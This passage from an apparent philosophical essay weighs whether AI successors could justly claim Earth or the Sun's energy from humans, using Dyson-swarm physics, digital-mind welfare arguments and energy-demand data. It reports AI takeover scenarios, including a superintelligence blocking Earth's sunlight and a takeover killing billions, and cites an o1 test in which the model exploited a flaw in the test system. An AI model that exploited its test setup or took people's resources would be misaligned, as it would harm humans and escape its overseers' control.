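Abundance can make it easier to justify moving someone. A government that wants to clear a valley has to say where the inhabitants will go, which is easier if there is good empty land over the hill. Successors could argue that if space contains enough for everyone, humans don't need the Earth either, and could live just as well in a large, comfortable habitat orbiting the Sun.

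The successors have to prove need, not humans, just as a tenant who has paid his rent doesn't have to show that he would be homeless without his flat. If there is room elsewhere for humans, there is presumably room for the successors too.

The substitute may also be worth less to the people who have to accept it. In his 1992 paper, Waldron argued that theft is wrong largely because it disrupts lives that people have planned around what they own. A replacement with the same market value does not repair those plans. The philosopher Cara Nine defends a strong right not to be displaced from one's home, based on people's attachment to the place where they live.

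Some attachments are harder to compensate for than others. A landlord who loses a block of flats can live just as well on another source of income. A family that has made wine for four generations loses more, although its children might have chosen other work anyway. People forced to leave a neighbourhood can make new friends, but this takes years. A people's bond with a sacred mountain may last as long as its culture does. Waldron himself wrote, in a passage that Sanderson quotes, that a people's claim that its lost lands are still the centre of its way of life may be as credible after a hundred years as at the start. Successors could not count on such claims fading with time.

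These attachments are a reason to protect particular places for the people who live in or care about them, but they would not justify humans keeping every mineral deposit on Earth, let alone reserving asteroids that nobody has visited.

### Who should move if both could

Waldron thinks that newcomers like the Israeli settlers, who have a country to go back to, should leave. AI systems would have no such country, because humans would have built them on Earth. In that respect they are more like the settlers' children than the settlers. This gives them a better claim to help than an invader has, and gives humans a reason to pay much of the cost if the machines are the ones to go, but it doesn't give the machines a right to evict anybody.

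If either side could move, the side that would lose less has the better reason to do so. That side is probably the machines, which may have little attachment to any particular landscape. An exception might arise if a village of three hundred people stood on the only site where a million digital minds could get power during the next ten years. Governments force people to sell their homes for reservoirs with less justification. But that case depends on the minds' real need for the site, and moving one village is very different from moving humanity.

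Where there is no such need, Kant's requirement of a contract seems right. Successors who wanted a place on Earth could make an offer, and anyone who preferred a new home in space could accept it. But New Zealand's history shows the danger of relying on signatures. Forty leading members of Ngai Tahu signed Kemp's Deed. According to Christchurch City Libraries' *Te Kerēme*, the Crown had also negotiated with rival tribes over Ngai Tahu land, and Ngai Tahu soon found that the Crown was not honouring its promises of schools, hospitals and access to the tribe's traditional food-gathering places. Humans bargaining with AI systems that understood the terms much better could be at an even greater disadvantage. Before signing, they would need advisers who did not answer to the other side and a chance to see the boundaries of what they were keeping.

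## Physical estimates: human needs beside the resources within reach

Whether successors would need anything that humans hold depends partly on how much energy people use, how much there is elsewhere, and how much of that anyone could reach.

### Ten billion people and one star

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth catches very little of it. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread out over a sphere of area 4π*d*², where *d* is the distance of 149.6 million kilometres. Dividing the first area by the second gives Earth's share:

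(*R* / 2*d*)² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth intercepts 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Almost all the rest misses every planet and goes into space.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts of power. Other estimates are nearer 18 trillion, so the average person has roughly two kilowatts. Ten billion people continuously using 100 kilowatts each, about fifty times as much, would need 10¹⁰ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁵ watts, or 2.6 parts in a trillion of the Sun's output. The Sun emits enough energy to supply them all for a year in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

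Suppose that a trillion digital minds also need 100 kilowatts each, or 10¹⁷ watts in total. That is more than half of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the scarcity premise would be true if they were confined to this planet. If they could collect sunlight in orbit around the Sun, they would need only about one part in four billion of the power available.

Burning fuel on Earth wouldn't meet the needs of beings that require a lot of energy, because nearly all the energy used here ends up as heat. By a rough calculation that ignores changes in clouds and ice, 10¹⁵ watts from fusion reactors would warm the planet by about half a degree Celsius, and 10¹⁷ watts would warm it by more than 40 degrees. There isn't much fuel either. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day. Earth's main attraction for such beings is that it is nearby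 and already has factories.

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilizations by whether they could use the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Ord adds a fourth level, all the galaxies a civilization could ever affect. The table compares Ord's round figures with the 10¹⁵ watts for humans.

| Source of power | Total in watts | Share that 10¹⁵ watts would take |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 part in 200 |
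| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 part in 400 billion |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 1 part in 4 × 10²² |
| All galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 part in 4 × 10³¹ |

If humanity kept all of the Sun's light, it would leave its successors all of the Milky Way's starlight except one part in a hundred billion. Black holes may offer a larger supply of energy than starlight. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of it. But 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas between the galaxies that may be too thinly spread to collect.

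The quantities in the last two rows matter less than their size suggests, because even the nearest star after the Sun is 4.25 light-years away. The Sun is therefore the relevant supply for successors who already exist.

### Taking Mercury apart

Collecting a large part of the Sun's output would require a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilization might build one. They were mainly interested in why no aliens have turned up, and wanted to show how easily an advanced civilization could spread. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can do.

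"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which is ample for mirrors. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The paper assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy and that a tenth of that energy goes into launching material off the planet, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. It also assumes that turning the material into collectors and positioning them takes five years.

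On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors can launch enough material in a year to make more than a hundred others, so growth is very fast once the first collectors are working. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

The starting array is modest. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so a square kilometre of array at one-third efficiency yields three billion watts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors. In the waterhole example, 12 litres of water each were enough to get the thirsty group to the lake. Three billion watts and the right machinery might likewise be enough to get successors to much larger resources.

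But the calculation depends on factories that can make more factories out of rock with no human help, and nobody has built one. It also depends on how long each round takes. If processing took fifty years instead of five, the swarm would take a few centuries, and the successors would need another source of power in the meantime.

Once a swarm existed, leaving the solar system would use very little of its energy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine probes that each carry a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. Their most energy-intensive version sends two 15-tonne fusion-powered probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. This takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, which the swarm could supply in six hours, even after losing two-thirds of the sunlight in collection and half the remainder in launching. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, the same launches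 would take 11,400 years.

They regard rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as their weakest assumptions. A probe moving that fast can explode if it hits a large grain, and the number of probes needed for one to survive rises exponentially with the amount of dust. At 99% of the speed of light, about 31 must be launched for one to reach the most distant galaxies. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives 31 to the power of ten, or hundreds of trillions. They concede that it would then be problematic to go beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies nearest to ours. Intergalactic dust would not affect whether anyone can use the Sun.

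### How many galaxies are within reach

A ship can't reach every galaxy that astronomers can see, because the space in between is expanding. Ord calculates the limit from the *scale factor*, *a*(*t*), which is the size of cosmic distances at time *t* compared with today. In a short time *dt*, light travels a distance *c dt*. Measured against the present spacing of the galaxies, this counts for only *c dt* / *a*(*t*), because the galaxies will have moved apart. Adding up every step from now on gives the greatest distance that light leaving today can cover:

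*D* = ∫ *c dt* / *a*(*t*) ≈ 16.5 billion light-years

The total is finite because the expansion is accelerating. Under the standard cosmological model, cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years, so each later stretch of a journey adds less to the total than the one before. Cosmologists call the limit the future event horizon. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) notes that it exists only in an accelerating universe.

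Ord estimates that the sphere within reach contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5% of the ones now visible. An astrophysics column in Big Think puts the limit at 18 billion light-years, which would make the volume about 30% larger. Each year of waiting puts only about one part in five billion of these resources out of reach.

Speed makes much more difference, because volume depends on the cube of distance. Ships that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach a thousandth of the total, or 20 million galaxies. At half the speed of light, Ord's rule gives 2.5 billion galaxies, while Armstrong and Sandberg count only 116 million. Ord assumes that ships speed up again along the way, but Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast after launch and slow down as space expands, which roughly halves the distance and cuts the volume by a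 factor of about eight. They also count only bright galaxies, so they find fewer than half as many in the same volume.

Both calculations assume that *dark energy*, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density. Recent measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of galaxies, have put this in doubt. According to *A New Window on Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025), DESI's second set of results, combined with observations of radiation left over from the early universe, differs from the standard model by 3.1 standard deviations. If the standard model were right, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 500 times. This is suggestive, but physicists usually require much stronger evidence before they claim a discovery.

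The interpretation is still in dispute. *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (2025) argues that the evidence for changing dark energy isn't robust, and questions whether the expansion is accelerating at all. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. In one model, they also find a 93.8% preference for a future in which the universe may eventually collapse. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, accepts that the data favour changing dark energy under one common way of describing it, but denies that they establish a new changing substance, since a different theory of gravity could produce the same expansion.

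If the acceleration stopped for good, the limit on reachable galaxies could disappear, although Ord warns that most matter may have decayed before anyone reached the more distant ones. If the universe collapsed, there would be a deadline. Neither possibility changes the Sun's power output, so the comparison between human needs and a single star doesn't depend on who is right.

Other civilizations may also have already claimed some distant resources, which would leave less for successors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Nobody seems to have come, which is some evidence that those galaxies are empty of civilizations, but Armstrong and Sandberg admit that probes could easily stay hidden. There is no sign that anyone else has claimed resources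 within the solar system.

### Leaving Earth its daylight

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would block Earth's sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky assumes that leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and doubts that a superintelligent AI would give up even that. Keeping Earth habitable could require giving up much more.

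One reason is that Earth moves, so the hole would have to move with it. A simpler design leaves a permanent gap all the way round the swarm, in the plane of Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point, this band would take up *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 parts in 100,000. That is roughly 100,000 times the size of the hole needed at any one moment.

The Sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so a gap at Mercury's distance has to be about 860,000 kilometres across for people on Earth to see the whole Sun. If the Sun were a point, 5,000 kilometres would be enough. A permanent band 860,000 kilometres wide takes up about 0.7% of the sphere. The builders could recover most of the light that passes through it by putting a second set of collectors farther out to catch what misses Earth. If they didn't, they would give up nearly three billion times the 10¹⁵ watts for ten billion people.

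Heat is a bigger problem. Most of the energy a swarm uses becomes waste heat, which the collectors give off as infrared radiation. A swarm that used the Sun's whole output would radiate about as much power as the Sun does. If the swarm had no gap to let sunlight through, Earth would get roughly its usual amount of energy, but in a form that plants can't use. A gap for daylight would raise the total to about twice the usual amount, and Earth's average temperature would rise by roughly 50 degrees.

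The builders could avoid this by pointing the swarm's radiators away from Earth. The review *Dyson Spheres* (2020) lists the starlight a sphere lets through and the sphere's temperature among the quantities that describe it, so neither is fixed in advance. But somebody would have to design the swarm with Earth in mind and keep clearing stray collectors out of the gap for as long as anyone lived here.

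The successors could also build a smaller swarm. An evenly spread swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's output would supply the trillion digital minds almost forty million times over and would hardly affect Earth. The successors would compete with humans for daylight only if they wanted nearly all of the Sun's output, which is far more than a trillion of them would need.

### The Sun as raw material

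Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, goes further in her essay *On Eating the Sun* and treats the Sun as material for making computers. She starts from a physical limit described by Seth Lloyd, that the number of calculations a computer can do per second is proportional to its total energy, most of which is in its mass. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Taylor therefore expects an AI far more intelligent than humans to turn at least half of the Sun into computers, fuel and other machinery, probably within 10,000 years. She thinks rival groups would do this to get ahead of each other, and that a single coordinated group would do it too, because it could always rebuild the machines as something else.

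Ten thousand years looks too short to take the Sun apart. Overcoming its gravity would take roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 million years, so finishing within 10,000 years would require about 2,000 times its present output. Removing half would take less, but still hundreds of times that output. The Sun's hydrogen contains enough nuclear energy for the job, but nobody knows how to release it that fast or what to do with the heat. Taylor's case that the technology will arrive in time rests mostly on how quickly inventions have come in the past.

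If the Sun were dismantled, a gap in the swarm would be no use, and Earth would need another source of light. A lamp that delivered Earth's present 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts would burn about half a tonne of fuel a second, at the efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg give for nuclear fusion, which would be trivial for anyone able to dismantle a star. The Sun's weaker gravity would be harder to deal with. If half the Sun's mass gradually moved out beyond Earth's orbit, Earth would drift to about twice its present distance, and the lamp would have to follow it.

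Even successors who wanted to conserve the Sun might put Earth in the dark. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) examines a shell that reflects all sunlight back into the Sun. The Sun would swell and its core would cool, so it would burn more slowly and last far longer.

How much of this humans have a right to prevent depends on what they need. If people need only power, food and shelter, 10¹⁵ watts could keep ten billion of them comfortable in habitats with artificial light. If they also need a living planet, with forests and oceans that run on sunlight, the figure is about 170 times higher, though still only the 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output that reach Earth. And if they need this particular planet under this particular Sun, nobody may take the Sun apart, even if artificial light could replace it. Successors who wanted more power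 than a partial swarm could supply would then have to go to another star, and the nearest is eight and a half years away at half the speed of light.

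## Welfare comparisons: what a small human share costs

Ten billion people could live well on a few trillionths of the Sun's output. An advocate of replacing humanity could reply that even this small share would do more good if it went to humanity's replacements. That is a benefit-based claim, like the pianist's claim to the neighbour's piano.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers may one day be able to build such beings. They prefer the term "super-beneficiaries" because "monster" is a disparaging name for someone with an extraordinarily good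 life.

### How a mind could get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could do better than humans, one of which is copying. It takes nine months to produce a baby and many years to produce an adult, but a computer can copy a finished mind as soon as there is hardware to run it on. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that being numerous doesn't make minds more efficient at turning resources into happiness. But it does strengthen their combined claim to those resources, and copying could make their numbers enormous.

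Digital minds may also take fewer resources to keep alive. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom think hardware costs will probably fall far enough to make something like this true, though they offer little evidence.

Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, since computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. At a thousand times human speed, a digital mind would live through eighty years of experience in about a month. Running faster takes more hardware, so speed doesn't necessarily reduce the resources needed for each year of experience. But it does mean that an existing digital mind could keep benefiting from extra resources long after a human had run out of uses for them.

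The most speculative of these routes is a wider range of pleasure. A few seconds in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much per second. Natural selection therefore favoured intense pain more than intense pleasure. Engineers could design a mind whose pleasures were as strong as the worst human pains, and remove the boredom that makes human pleasures fade. The critical essay gives reasons to doubt both ideas. It is hard to say what makes one being's pleasure more intense than another's, and a mind that never got bored might do nothing but repeat the same pleasure for ever.

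Some routes to super-beneficiaries work only on particular theories of well-being. For example, if a good life means getting what one wants, an engineer could create a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Satisfying it completely would take almost no resources, though this may be a stronger reason to doubt the theory than to build the mind. But super-beneficiaries would be possible if even one of the nine routes worked.

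### Why more galaxies do not answer the claim

Suppose that a digital mind runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. If machines could use all 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach Earth, they could run

1.7 × 10¹⁷ / 20 = 8.5 × 10¹⁵ minds,

or 850,000 for each of ten billion humans. Real machines would waste some of the energy, but even at 1% efficiency there would be 8,500 minds for every human. If their lives were as good as human lives, a utilitarian who cared only about the total would want them to have the sunlight.

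Suppose the successors already have the rest of the Sun's output, which could run about 2 × 10²⁵ minds. Adding Earth's sunlight would increase their number by less than a billionth, but it would still add 8.5 quadrillion lives, as many as before. Similarly, if a charity that saves ten million people a year could save one more with the money it spends on office flowers, that person's life would not be worth less because the charity had saved so many others.

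A benefit-based claim, unlike a need-based one, depends on what each side could do with the next watt. If the successors can always use another watt to run another happy mind, each extra watt is worth as much to them after they have a million galaxies as it was at the start.

Digital minds can also have real needs because they are easy to copy and need few resources to run. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to delete them as soon as better versions are available. A mind facing deletion needs electricity, and electricity from elsewhere would save it. But most of the 8.5 quadrillion minds in the example do not exist yet, so they have no such need.

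Population ethicists have long disputed whether that matters. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people", so on his view there is no duty to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom object to a strict version of this view, on which actions matter only if they make existing people better or worse off. It would imply that nobody has a moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. The critical essay replies that someone can reject the strict version and still think that creating extra happy people is neutral. If it is neutral, successors would have to claim Earth's sunlight on behalf of minds that already exist. Those minds might want it in order to run faster, but each further increase in speed takes more resources as they approach the limits of the technology.

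Many people would object instead on the basis of rights. Surgeons may not take a healthy man's kidney just because someone else would gain more years from it, and moral theories based on rights generally protect property in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom accept this but argue that ordinary policies could still put humans at a disadvantage. Suppose a government pays every resident, digital or human, the same basic income. As digital minds multiply, the payment could fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spent each dollar where it did the most good, it might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

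The critical essay answers the basic-income case well. Many welfare states pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people consider this unfair to everyone else. In a mostly digital society, humans would be the residents with expensive needs, so a government could protect them by paying them more for the same reason.

### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. The first gives all resources to humans, the second gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

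A utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should regard the third policy as about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, the third policy may also be at least 90% as good as humans having everything, because digital minds would make the economy much larger.

The paper doesn't explain where the 90% comes from. Presumably the reasoning is that extra wealth makes less and less difference to people who are already rich. The critical essay notes that Bostrom was less sure of this in an earlier paper, where he speculated that advanced technology might offer humans expensive new ways to live much better.

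A simple model gives some idea of whether 90% is plausible. Suppose every tenfold increase in a person's power supply adds the same amount of well-being, and life is just worth living at 100 watts. The table divides 0.01% of three power totals among ten billion people.

| Total to divide | Power per person | How good this is compared with humans having everything |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1,700 watts | 24% |
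| The Sun | 3.8 × 10¹² watts | 73% |
| All galaxies within reach | 4 × 10³² watts | 88% |

These percentages depend heavily on the model. If well-being stopped rising at a level of wealth that the 0.01% share could provide, the share would be as good as having everything. If every watt were as valuable as the one before, the share would be only 0.01% as good.

The size of the total matters if people gain less and less from additional resources. An agreement that gave humans 0.01% of the reachable universe could be very generous, but the same share of Earth, before anyone had expanded into space, would be a disaster, because each person would get only about one and a half square metres of land. Abundance therefore makes a compromise much easier for humans to accept, although it does not defeat the benefit-based claim.

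The third policy is still second best for a strict total utilitarian, because the human share of the reachable galaxies' starlight could instead run about 2 × 10⁴¹ digital minds at 20 watts each. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that a simple utilitarian theory, if everyone complied with it, would require humans to hand over everything and die out once they were no longer useful. They defend the compromise mainly as a hedge against moral error, a way of respecting different moral views, and a bargain.

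The third policy is a hedge for someone who thinks total utilitarianism and a human-centred view are equally likely to be correct. If she scores each policy out of 100 on each view and averages the scores, the third policy gets about 95, using Shulman and Bostrom's figures. The other two get about 50 each, because each does very well on one view and very badly on the other.

But this assumes that a perfect score on one view is worth as much as a perfect score on the other. If she compared absolute amounts of well-being instead, the enormous number of possible digital lives could outweigh everything else, even if she thought total utilitarianism was probably false. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to this result, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for humans.

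The case for a bargain is stronger while nobody knows who will end up in control. Suppose that without a deal the winner will take everything and the loser will get nothing it values. Total utilitarians should then accept the third policy unless their chance of winning is above 99.99%, and humans should accept it unless theirs is above about 90%. Both sides should therefore prefer a deal under almost every balance of power, even before counting the damage a fight would do.

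But once the successors were certain to win, they would have no selfish reason to keep the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom consider this a harder problem than describing a good division. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds who have good lives and want to protect the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom worry that this would mean engineering someone's consent, and ask how people would feel about parents who altered their children's genes to make them loyal. But they also point out that most people think it acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly.

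### How much humans should have

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest three minimum shares for humans, ordered from the strongest case to the weakest. The first is that everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that each person should get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to them. The third is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, perhaps 10%.

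Even a quadrillionth is a large amount of power. By Ord's estimate for the reachable galaxies, it comes to 4 × 10³¹ watts, as much as 100,000 Suns produce. Ten billion such shares would add up to 0.001% of the total, a tenth of what humans get under the three-policy compromise.

The 10% share is a thousand times larger than the share in that compromise and needs a different justification. In the simple model above, it would raise the human score only from 88% to 97%, while lowering a total utilitarian's score by nearly ten percentage points. Humans might still want the larger share for the influence it gives them, since they may care about what happens in the rest of the universe as well as their own comfort.

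Bostrom and Shulman also observe that under total utilitarianism, it doesn't matter where or when good things happen. A society that wanted to give that view some influence could therefore follow it mostly in distant galaxies and the far future, and leave the area around the Sun to people who care about it. A strict total utilitarian would want the Sun as well, but a society that takes several moral views seriously doesn't have to satisfy any of them completely.

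### Would an indifferent machine leave Earth alone?

Some supporters of effective accelerationism think humans don't need a bargain because the solar system is so big that superintelligent AI would have no use for Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune doesn't mean he will give a stranger $77. That is about the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. An AI that could use every watt and cared about nothing on Earth would do slightly worse by letting sunlight reach Earth, so it would block it.

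The loss could be equivalent to much more than $77 of Arnault's money. Without a second set of collectors, a permanent gap would let 0.7% of sunlight escape, equivalent to $1.2 billion.

One objection is that humans could pay for their sunlight through trade. Under the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to supply itself with hot dogs and buns, and its less productive neighbour Sylvania needs 50. By specialising and trading, they cut this to 25 and 45. But the principle assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. If Freedonia could make more from Sylvania's land than it gains from the trade, it would profit by taking the land. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth the cost of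 their hay.

Another objection is that an AI might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that if a company's AI left for the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another, because companies want systems that persist with difficult problems. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found that its target was not running and exploited a flaw in the test system to start it and get the answer. This is evidence of persistence, but an AI could work hard on an assigned problem without wanting all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with a hundred goals would have a reason to collect more energy if even one of them had no natural stopping point.

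In a follow-up, Yudkowsky clarifies that he is attacking one step in an argument, the step from the solar system's size to an AI sparing people. He is right that size alone gives an indifferent machine no reason to spare anybody. Arnault could easily spend $77, but whether he does depends on whether he wants what it buys. An AI that did care about people could spare them even if the solar system were small. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so powering everyone's body would take about 800 billion watts, less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

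The AI researcher Paul Christiano questions whether the machine would be completely indifferent. Humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, spend more than a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. He sees no good reason to be confident that AI systems would spend less than a trillionth. He reasons that minds with many messy preferences have many chances to include some kindness, and that developers train AI on human writing and reward it for treating people well. He still thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, partly because of conflict during the takeover.

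A billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice what Earth receives. A trillionth would provide 38 kilowatts each for ten billion people, which would be plenty for life in artificial habitats but far too little to maintain Earth's daylight. If the AI controlled a whole galaxy, a trillionth of its power would be enough for both.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond that an AI would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. Otherwise, it might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. It might also alter humans to suit its other preferences, as conservationists might remove parasites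 from nature if they could.

These examples show that a little kindness could go badly wrong. They are less convincing as a reason to expect extinction, because humans survive in several of them. As Christiano points out, someone trying to help another creature will usually try something else if it hates the help. But he is generalising from a single species, and nobody knows whether training produces the same kind of concern. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also written for the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that survival is possible but that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. The evidence on kindness does not seem strong enough to justify that much confidence.

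### What a machine would do and what it may do

The comparison with Arnault is a prediction about how a machine would behave, and it doesn't show that the machine would be entitled to Earth's sunlight. Arnault may be free to refuse a stranger who asks him for $77, but he isn't free to take $77 from the stranger's wallet. Humans already have their sunlight, so they would only be asking the machine not to take it.

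Arnault's fortune would not prevent him from stealing the money, but if he did steal it, he could not plead need as a starving man could. Abundance likewise cannot make a machine behave well, but it can remove need as a justification for displacing humanity.

The machine in Yudkowsky's prediction may not be a super-beneficiary either, because it could be extremely capable and feel nothing. In that case, a hedonistic utilitarian would have no reason to give it any resources for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares do not oppose sharing the universe with other minds. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they reject the idea that AIs are bad and humans good, while insisting that people alive today deserve life, happiness and freedom. They also think confining humanity to a small, comfortable enclosure would be a tragedy if the rest of the universe went to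 waste.

Giving away 99.99% of everything looks like a good compromise because Shulman and Bostrom assume that the recipients would have wonderful lives. If the recipients felt nothing, a hedonistic utilitarian would see almost no value in this division, and humans would have good reason to ask for far more than 0.01%.

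## Evidence about Earth's limits: scarcity before expansion

The Sun gives off enough energy for ten billion people and a trillion digital minds, but so far nobody can collect more than a tiny fraction of it. If successors exist before anyone has built an industry in space, they will have to use power stations, chips and land that humans hold. The scarcity premise could well be true during this period.

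### What could run out on Earth

Metals are probably a minor problem in the long run, since the copper in a computer can be recycled. But using energy produces waste heat, which Earth can normally shed only by becoming warmer.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 70% of what reaches it, and radiates about the same amount back into space. Suppose people and machines released another 1%, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, from nuclear fuel. That is more than 60 times as much energy as humanity uses now, or about six doublings (2⁶ = 64). The power that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. Earth's surface averages 288 degrees on that scale, so to radiate 1% more it would have to warm by about a quarter of 1%:

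288 × 0.01 / 4 ≈ 0.7 degrees Celsius

This leaves out melting ice, extra water vapour and changes in clouds, which amplify warming. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 degrees. The extra heat in this example is 2.4 watts per square metre, so the eventual warming would be closer to 2 degrees. Three more doublings of that heat would bring it to 8% of absorbed sunlight, which would be catastrophic.

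Ten billion people using 100 kilowatts each would take five-sixths of the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. The rest would support two billion digital minds at the same 100 kilowatts, or ten trillion if each ran on 20 watts like a human brain. At today's average of two kilowatts per person, ten billion people would use less than 2% of the total. Whether Earth is too small for both groups therefore depends on how much power each person and each digital mind uses.

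Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid the heat problem, because they use sunlight that Earth would largely have absorbed anyway, but they need land. Panels in sunny places average about 40 watts per square metre over day and night, so generating 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would take 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa. Engineers could also offset additional heat by reflecting sunlight away, perhaps with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would be slightly dimmer for everyone below, and someone would have to keep renewing the particles for as long as the machines ran.

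### The queue for electricity

Data centres are far from these limits. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. It expected their use to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of world demand. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 puts the 2030 figure at 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

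Using 485 terawatt-hours in a year means an average of 55 billion watts, about one part in 22,000 of the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts in the heat example. At 17% growth a year, data centres alone would reach the level in the heat example in about 64 years. This illustrates compound growth and is not a forecast; the IEA expects growth slower than 17% for the rest of this decade. Changing efficiency also makes long-run energy use hard to predict. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but that newer uses, such as generating video, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

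Data centre developers currently lack grid connections and equipment. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can currently supply at their peak, Asianet Newsable reports, though the IEA doubts that companies will build them all. In the UK, 140 proposed schemes could require 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* lists waits of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines.

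These shortages come from delays. There may be plenty of gas in the ground, but a turbine that arrives in 2031 can't power a data centre when it opens in 2028. Humanity's successors could face the same difficulty on a larger scale before they expand into space.

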